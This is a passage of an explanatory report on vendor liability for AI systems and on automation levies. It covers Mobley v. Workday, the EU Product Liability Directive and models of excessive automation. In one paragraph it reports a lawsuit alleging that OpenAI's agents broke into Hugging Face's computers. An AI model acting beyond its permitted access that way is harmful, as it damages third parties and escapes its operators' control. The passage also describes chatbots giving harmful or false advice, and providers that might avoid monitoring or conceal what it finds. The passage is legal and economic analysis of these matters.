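A company that is liable because it exercises control can reduce its liability by exercising less. In 1991, a US court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it removed offensive posts from its message boards. A service could therefore protect itself by not moderating at all, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that incentive.

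In 2020, while resisting a California law that would have made many of its drivers employees, Uber gave up some control by letting many of them set their own fares. It withdrew the option in 2021, after voters had approved an exemption for companies like Uber. Drivers who liked setting their own fares benefited while the option lasted, but an AI provider's clients would not benefit in the same way if the provider stopped looking for dangerous failures.

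Suppose the provider could spend $5,000 a year on software that detects sudden jumps in refusals, and that this would cut the insurer's expected loss from $300,000 to $250,000. If monitoring made the provider liable for a tenth of the remaining loss, it would expect to pay $25,000 in damages on top of the $5,000. The provider would therefore be better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would save the insurer ten times what the software costs.

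Under the chip rule, by contrast, a shop reduced its liability by installing the terminal. If the provider similarly owed a tenth of the loss unless it monitored, it could avoid an expected $30,000 in damages by spending $5,000 on monitoring. The rule would also need to require the provider to warn the insurer when it found a problem. Otherwise, the provider could avoid the damages by monitoring but keep quiet about what it found, as Timberline did about its bug.

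The insurer might not welcome this much monitoring, because claims files contain medical and financial records. Some clients pay for the provider to keep no copy of what they send. A provider that deletes everything immediately cannot compare this month's refusals with last month's, so the integrator would have to monitor them instead.

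## When can outsiders claim against the vendor?

Someone harmed by a client's AI product will usually claim against the client. Jake Moffatt claimed against Air Canada after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay.

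In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another.

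Moffatt did not need to sue the chatbot's supplier, because he had bought his ticket from Air Canada and Air Canada could pay. Outsiders have more reason to pursue the vendor if the client is bankrupt, if the law does not hold the client liable, or if the same product may have harmed them through many clients.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers that had rejected him through its recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. He says another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

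Federal laws against hiring discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. Mobley argued that this covered Workday. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, let his main claims continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional part of their role, such as rejecting applicants.

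Most software companies would not meet this test. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email company that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. But Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, and Workday advertised on its website that its software could do this automatically.

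Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because he had not alleged facts showing intent. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice significantly disadvantages a protected group. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling shows only that a vendor can be liable if such facts are proved.

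### The arguments against treating Workday as an agent

Workday argued that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what their agents do but don't let anyone sue the agents themselves. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin replied that *Miller* was meant to protect individuals with limited resources, which does not describe Workday.

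Another objection is that agents normally work under the direction of the person who appointed them, and employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. But almost every software customer can do the same. The real difference between Workday and a spreadsheet company is how much of the decision the employer has handed over.

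That is a question of fact, and Workday says the answer is very little, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Chang's test is whether recruiters treat the software's recommendation as one input among several or almost always follow it. The test seems sensible, but applying it may require evidence about how recruiters behaved at hundreds of companies. A quick rejection in the middle of the night doesn't settle the question, because the employer might have told the system to reject anyone without a particular licence.

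Vendors also argue that agent liability would heavily burden the software industry. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and survived, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. But if the contract makes the employer cover the vendor's losses, the vendor has less reason to test its product, though the rejected applicant can still sue the vendor as well as the employer.

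The theory would rarely apply to a provider. Chang excludes companies that only publish a model for others to run, because no employer has delegated anything to them. He also contrasts Workday with OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in 2025. In that case, a journalist recognised within about 90 minutes that an answer from ChatGPT was false, so the journalist was still the one making the decision. A provider that sells an integrator access to a model falls somewhere between these examples, but is probably closer to OpenAI than to Workday.

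### What the courts have decided since, and what remains unproven

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. At that stage, plaintiffs have to show little more than that the claim is plausible, and certification mainly lets them notify others who could join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

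Two rulings in 2026 also helped the plaintiffs. In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal on that point immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). This part of the case could still fail on a later appeal because, according to HR Dive (2026), two federal appeals courts have held that applicants cannot bring such claims.

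The June ruling may matter more to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants who live elsewhere can rely on that law too. She also held that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, so an applicant in Ohio might now have a claim against one of them under California law.

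In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- For the great majority of the 15,000, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them at all.
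- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever the software did. A proper test would compare how often similar older and younger applicants advanced at employers with and without the features.

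The number of rejections also proves little on its own. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. The plaintiffs still have to show that protected groups were at a disadvantage, that the tools caused this, and that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request for class actions and Workday's motion to break up the age group.

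### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Mobley needs an unusual legal theory because he has no contract with Workday and suffered no physical injury. People injured by a product have an easier route. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

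The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the vendor's own servers. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. An integrator would normally be the manufacturer of its agent, and the provider's model would probably count as a component. The provider can defend itself by showing that the integrator's design of the finished product caused the defect. A client that substantially modifies the product can become liable as a manufacturer.

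Several rules help claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm. These rules could include parts of the EU AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

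Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. They can divide the compensation costs among themselves, so an integrator that has indemnified its provider may have to reimburse the provider. The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree in advance not to recover the cost from that company.

One difficulty for claims about AI is distinguishing software from information. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The new directive also excludes mere information, so a provider might argue that it does not cover a chatbot's harmful advice. The claimant could reply that the software generated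 the advice and was itself defective.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and they can't claim for property or data they use only for work. According to the directive's introduction, pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive, which leaves them to other laws.

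The US Supreme Court has justified the economic loss rule on the grounds that manufacturers could otherwise face unlimited claims and that businesses can deal with financial losses by contract. Both reasons would also support this limit, but the second is much weaker for policyholders and job applicants, who never had a chance to negotiate.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these excluded losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. But the directive would not have created new grounds for compensation where national law provided none, and many countries restrict negligence claims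 for pure economic loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Some countries are likely to be late, since only four of the 27 met the Platform Work Directive's deadline a week earlier.

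### Negligence claims against American AI companies

The United States has no comparable federal law, so most claims there depend on state law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey apply these rules to model developers in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), published by the research organisation RAND. They conclude that developers already face a significant risk of liability, especially if they fall short of the industry's leading safety practices, such as thorough testing and safeguards against misuse. They are less sure how courts will rule when someone else deliberately misuses a model, and they expect states to differ.

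Under this standard, when one provider adopts an effective test, an injured person can also cite it as evidence that a competitor should have done the same. But if a court relied too heavily on industry practice, providers would escape liability for a danger that none of them had tested for.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests how courts may handle claims over physical harm. A mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability and negligence claims continue, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

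Outsiders may also be harmed when a provider loses control of its own agents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in the insurer's case because OpenAI ran the agents itself and no client had chosen their task.

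### State laws and proposals in Congress

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming, as Air Canada did, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law does not create any new grounds for a claim.

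Since October 2026, a narrower rule in Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In some discrimination cases over automated decisions, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between the AI's developer and the company using it, based on how much each was to blame.

Two proposals in Congress would go further:

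- **The AI LEAD Act**, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Injured people and governments could sue developers over careless design, missing warnings or unreasonably dangerous defects. Clients would mainly be liable if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill counts financial injury as harm and would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability.
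- **The SAFE AI Act** would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer.

Neither is law. The AI LEAD Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

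The AI LEAD Act would help the insurer's policyholders more than the SAFE AI Act draft would, because it covers financial losses. The SAFE AI Act draft seems to fit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face better than a refused insurance claim. The insurer bought its agent partly to refuse claims, so the parties could argue for years about whether a particular refusal was an "unintended action".

### How jurors divide the blame

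American juries often decide what share of the fault each party bears, and these shares can determine how much the injured person receives. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans judged written cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and each participant judged two.

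Participants first divided the blame among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that ran it, and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault and divided the blame again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) put some blame on the AI in at least one of them. The AI received some blame in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts. In 71 of those 97, some of the AI's share later moved to the victim or the user rather than all going to the company. Part of this shift was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of the 95 verdicts where they could make the comparison.

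Three participants who judged the manuscript case each initially put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. The table shows their second verdicts and what a victim with a $100,000 loss could collect if the user had no money.

| Second verdict: victim / company / user | Company pays only its own share | Company can be made to pay the user's share too |
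|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The third cut the company's share below its original 40%, so the victim would receive $25,000 less than under the first verdict if each party pays only its own share.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, the rule in the last column, for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. It would protect victims when a user can't pay, but not when jurors shift blame onto the victims. The experiment found little sign that jurors would find a rich company slightly at fault just so that the victim gets paid, which is one worry about such rules. When participants learned about rules with a threshold like this one, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared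 with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

The participants read short descriptions online and did not hear from lawyers or discuss the cases with other jurors, so real juries may behave differently. The insurer's case also differs from the ones they read because the user would be a large company, which jurors might be readier to blame than an ordinary person.

### The policyholders and the clerks

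The insurer's policyholders have a straightforward claim against the insurer, which promised to pay valid claims. They need the integrator only if the insurer can't pay. The one advantage of claiming against the integrator is that its liability cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If the integrator owed policyholders the full $1.5 million in compensation from the earlier breakdown, it could not use the cap to reduce this to $500,000. But the integrator has only $1 million in assets, and it might ask the insurer to cover what it owes.

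The main obstacle is that the policyholders lost only money. The closest precedents in the United States concern independent adjusters, who investigate claims for insurers. In *Sanchez v. Lindsey Morden* (1999), a California appeal court held that an adjuster owed the policyholder no duty of care, partly because the policyholder could already sue the insurer. In *Morvay v. Hanover* (1986), New Hampshire's supreme court held that investigators did owe the policyholder a duty of care. An integrator whose agent assesses claims does similar work, so a policyholder might succeed against it in a state like New Hampshire but probably not in California.

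European policyholders could try claiming under data protection law. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. EU law restricts such decisions, and people can claim compensation for financial losses that a breach causes. The integrator would probably reply that it processes data only on the insurer's instructions, which would limit its liability.

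| Outsider | Claim on the insurer | Claim on the integrator | Claim on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder wrongly refused payment | Yes | Possible in some places | Very unlikely |
| Policyholder refused because of race or disability | Likely | Possible but untested | Unlikely |
| Policyholder injured as a result of a refusal | Possible | Possible if the agent was defective | Possible if the model was defective |
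| Clerk replaced by the agent | Ordinary employment rights only | No, unless the clerk's job transferred to it | No |

The claim in the third row would be hard to prove. Suppose the agent refuses to pay for repairs to a storm-damaged roof, and the ceiling later falls on the policyholder. The EU directive covers this kind of injury, but the vendors would argue that the storm or the lack of repairs caused it. A patient would have a stronger case if a health insurer refused to pay for urgent treatment.

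The 40 clerks have no claim against either vendor for the loss of their jobs. The insurer decided to cut the jobs, and selling it a cheaper way to handle claims is lawful. Even if the agent turns out to be much worse than advertised, the clerks still have no claim, because the integrator made its promises to the insurer. In Britain, the clerks could claim against the integrator as their employer if their jobs transferred to it.

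The clerks might have another claim if the insurer had used an AI tool to choose which 40 of the 60 to dismiss. If the tool had disproportionately picked clerks older than 40, those clerks could sue the insurer for age discrimination and use Mobley's theory against the tool's vendor, since Lin's reasoning covers dismissal as well as hiring. This claim would only address bias in the choice, so an insurer that chose fairly could still dismiss 40 people without either vendor owing them anything.

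## Do job losses from AI justify charging anyone?

Since the insurer's 40 clerks can't sue either vendor over their lost jobs, only the state could make anyone pay. Most of their lost pay is a transfer to others rather than a loss to the economy, so the case for a corrective charge depends on two claims, that AI is costing people work and that firms replace more workers than is good for the economy. Research from 2026 partly supports the first claim, but the support for the second is almost entirely theoretical.

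### What the 2026 employment studies found

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compares their employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

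The sample shows no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

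The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Exposed occupations differ from others in several ways, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when they adjust for some of these differences.

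| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

With all three adjustments, chance alone could explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage. But adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect from the estimate, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.

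Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation in a response to an earlier version of the study, which put the decline at 16%. In favour of the AI explanation, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the study can't show how much.

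French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) in October. They combined administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29:

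| Change since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Departures from permanent jobs | −23% | −6% |

The most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, so this doesn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs each year. The study shows that the job market is harder to enter, but it doesn't show that firms that use AI intensively are shrinking, because their total employment does not differ significantly from that of other firms.

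In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a broader cause, though AI could still have worsened the decline in the exposed jobs.

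Other Canadian research is also consistent with both explanations. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. *The Weakest Link* (2026) attributes part of the deterioration in young Canadians' job prospects to the slowing economy. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get hired.

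If AI mostly reduces hiring, the insurer's 40 clerks are an unusual case. An insurer that loses six clerks a year and replaces none can cut 40 jobs in under seven years without dismissing anybody. The people who lose out are applicants it never interviewed. A charge on redundancies would not apply to this insurer, and nobody could identify the applicants to compensate them.

### Firms that changed their minds

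Some firms have cut staff and then found they still needed people. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the roles were not redundant, and let the workers choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

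The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again.

Neither Commonwealth Bank nor Klarna appears to have recovered any money from an AI vendor. The bank went on paying the wages it had hoped to save, and Klarna paid for new recruits. The bank's staff also faced weeks of uncertainty, and Klarna's customers got worse service. But a firm that pays for its own staffing mistakes has good reason to correct them, so these cases do little to justify an extra charge. A stronger argument would have to show that firms cut too many jobs even when the AI works.

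### A model in which every firm automates too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that job losses from AI justify a charge. In their model, each firm gains from replacing its own workers, but those workers then buy less, and other firms lose most of those sales.

The model has N identical firms in one sector. Each begins with one worker per task, paid a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so each replacement saves s = w − c. Firms also pay to integrate AI into each task. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and k measures how fast the integration cost rises. A firm that has automated a share α of its tasks pays kα to integrate the next one.

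Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their old pay w through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Replacing a worker therefore costs the sector ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales.

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It automates until the saving, minus its own share of the loss, equals the integration cost:

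α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and stop earlier:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), displaced workers recover 30% of their pay (η = 0.3), and there are very many firms. For clerks earning $60,000 a year, AI would cost $18,000 per job and save the firm $42,000, while the sector would lose 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000 = $21,000 in sales. Each firm takes almost no account of the lost sales, so it automates at twice the rate that would be best for all the firms together.

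Suppose k is $60,000 and every insurer starts with 60 clerks. Each job then costs about $1,000 more to integrate than the one before. An insurer acting alone replaces 42 clerks, because the 42nd job costs $42,000 to integrate and saves $42,000. As a group, the insurers would do best if each stopped at 21.

| This insurer replaces | Each rival replaces | Saving after AI costs | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit |
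|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | $882,000 | $220,500 | $441,000 | +$220,500 |
| 42 | 21 | $1,764,000 | $882,000 | $441,000 | +$441,000 |
| 42 | 42 | $1,764,000 | $882,000 | $882,000 | $0 |
| 21 | 42 | $882,000 | $220,500 | $882,000 | −$220,500 |

An insurer earns $220,500 more by replacing 42 clerks than by replacing 21, whatever its rivals do. So all the insurers replace 42, and lost sales cancel the entire gain. An agreement to stop at 21 would not last, because each insurer would profit from breaking it.

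A charge of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per replaced worker would fix this by making each firm pay for the lost sales it ignores. With many firms, the charge is $21,000 per job. If the original insurer still cut 40 jobs, it would owe $840,000 based on one year's wages, a little under half of the $1.9 million it gains from the agent. That total is more than the integrator's $500,000 fee, so the integrator could not absorb it without raising its price.

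In this model, the charge corrects a loss to the owners of other firms, so it is justified even if nobody cares about the clerks. The $840,000 does not measure what the clerks lose.

### Does the $21,000 charge hold up?

The biggest problem is that buyers gain what the firms lose. The basic model fixes the sector's output, so when displaced workers spend less, the price falls until buyers take the same amount. For each replaced worker, the firms lose $21,000 in sales, and buyers as a group pay $21,000 less for the same products. That makes the loss a pecuniary externality, which on the standard view is no reason to charge anyone.

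The "efficient" level of automation is therefore the one that maximizes the firms' combined profits, which is also what a cartel would choose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a planner who cares about workers' incomes too and wants even less automation, but that planner also measures everything in money and ignores lower prices. In an extension where AI raises output, they acknowledge that their measure understates consumers' gains.

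The loss is more serious if prices don't fall, because firms would then sell less and leave workers and equipment idle, which is a real waste. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France found a hint of this in a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. However, the model leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when spending weakens across the economy.

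The basic version of the model also leaves out a lot of spending by assuming that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop this assumption in a version without integration costs. There, sales stop falling once owners spend a share ℓ/s of their profits in the sector. With the numbers above, that share is half, the same as for workers, so the problem disappears in that version if owners and workers have similar spending habits.

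Once integration costs are included, owners' spending cannot close the gap, because the 42nd replacement leaves them no extra profit to spend. But the insurer pays $18,000 to AI vendors and $42,000 for integration on that job, and in the model none of that $60,000 returns as sales. The engineers and consultants who receive it presumably buy insurance too, so zero seems too low, though the actual amount depends on where they live and what they buy.

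The size of the charge depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Charge per job | Charge for 40 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21,000 | $840,000 |
| Seven insurers instead of many | $18,000 | $720,000 |
| Clerks recover 80% of their pay | $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Clerks spend 5% of their income on insurance | $2,100 | $84,000 |
| Clerks recover all their pay | $0 | $0 |

The 5% figure is more realistic than 50% for a single industry. But clerks who lose their jobs also cut back on food, rent and holidays, so other industries lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model therefore understates the problem. This is a fair point, but anyone who counts lost sales across the whole economy also has to count the new spending by owners, AI companies and customers with cheaper insurance.

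If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would be automating too slowly, and the charge would become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

They also say that mass layoffs together with shrinking profits, especially in industries with many competing firms, would support their theory. Layoffs have not reached the necessary scale, and the paper describes its result as "a structural vulnerability" rather than an active crisis. The payroll data through June 2026 are consistent with that. For now, the model is a reason to watch profits in industries such as customer support, but a weak basis for charging an insurer $840,000.

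### Workers who cannot borrow or change careers

Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slowing automation depends on workers' access to credit rather than on sales. Displaced workers lose income immediately, while many of the benefits of automation arrive years later, after people have moved into new work. An insurer that can borrow at 6% is willing to wait for those benefits, but a clerk who can borrow only on a credit card at 25% needs money now. The insurer decides based on its own interest rate, so it automates faster than it would if it considered the clerk's situation.

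Unlike the lost-sales problem, this one would exist even if there were only one insurer. A more direct remedy is to lend displaced workers money or pay them better benefits. But Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation brings worthwhile gains even when social insurance is generous, as long as some workers remain short of cash.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) models an economy in which people choose a career when young and those in routine jobs cannot switch later. In the model, a tax on robots helps these workers by supporting their wages. As they retire, younger people who knew about automation when they chose their careers replace them, and the optimal tax falls to zero.

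By that reasoning, the case for a charge is strongest for a 55-year-old clerk with no realistic prospect of a new career. Yet the American data show the damage among people aged 22 to 25, with no comparable gap for older workers. Students choosing a degree in 2026 know about AI, whereas those who chose in 2019 could not have known about ChatGPT, so a charge based on this theory should be temporary. The current evidence also gives little reason to make it large.

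Beraja and Zorzi's argument applies better to young people. A graduate who can't find a first job usually has little savings and, in the United States, generally can't claim unemployment benefits without a record of earnings. A charge on AI could slow the loss of entry-level jobs, but extending benefits or loans to new graduates would help them whether or not AI was why they couldn't find work.

### The case for general social insurance

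Many economists regard job losses as an ordinary result of technical progress. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, points out that new jobs offset the losses in earlier technological revolutions. It accepts that AI can replace workers, but adds that AI can also make them more productive and so raise demand for their labour. DG Trésor thinks it is too early to measure the overall effect and favours helping workers retrain.

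General social insurance has the practical advantage that nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. An insurance clerk who loses their job needs the same help whether the employer bought an AI agent, moved the work abroad or merged with a rival. Even with millions of records, the 2026 studies could not isolate the effect of AI, so a tax office would struggle to do it for one insurance company.

Employers' explanations wouldn't settle whether AI caused a job loss. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes use AI as an excuse for redundancies they would have made anyway. Blaming AI can currently make a firm look modern, but if each AI redundancy cost it $21,000, the firm would probably attribute the cuts to restructuring instead.

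Even in the lost-sales model, social insurance could close much of the gap between the number of clerks each insurer replaces and the jointly best number. If wage insurance and retraining raised the share of pay that displaced clerks recovered from 30% to 80%, the jointly best number would rise from 21 to 36, close to the 42 that each insurer chooses. A universal basic income would not have this effect, because the insurers' customers would receive it whether or not the insurers cut jobs. But the model doesn't count the cost of funding the benefits. For 40 clerks, the extra support would cost $1.2 million a year if it all came from public money.

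Someone has to bear the cost of supporting dismissed workers, and there is precedent for charging their employers. American states generally set higher unemployment insurance taxes for employers whose former workers claim more benefits. An insurance company that dismissed 40 clerks would pay more tax, and the state would not need to determine whether AI was the reason. Employers that simply stop hiring would not pay more under this system, but a charge on AI redundancies wouldn't cover them either.

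It also charges the company that made the decision. None of the theories of excessive automation gives a special reason to charge the vendor, because the harm comes from replacing workers, and the same agent can replace many workers at one client and none at another. If another insurer bought the agent to settle claims faster and kept all 60 clerks, there would be no lost pay to correct, but the integrator would earn the same $500,000.

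## How would a levy on AI work, and who would really pay it?

Most of the levies that American politicians and executives proposed in 2026 would charge AI companies, not the employers that decide whether to replace people. A few large AI companies are easier to tax than thousands of employers whose reasons for cutting staff are hard to check. But an AI company's sales are a poor measure of how many people its clients dismiss, and the company may pass the tax on to those clients.

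### Choosing what to tax

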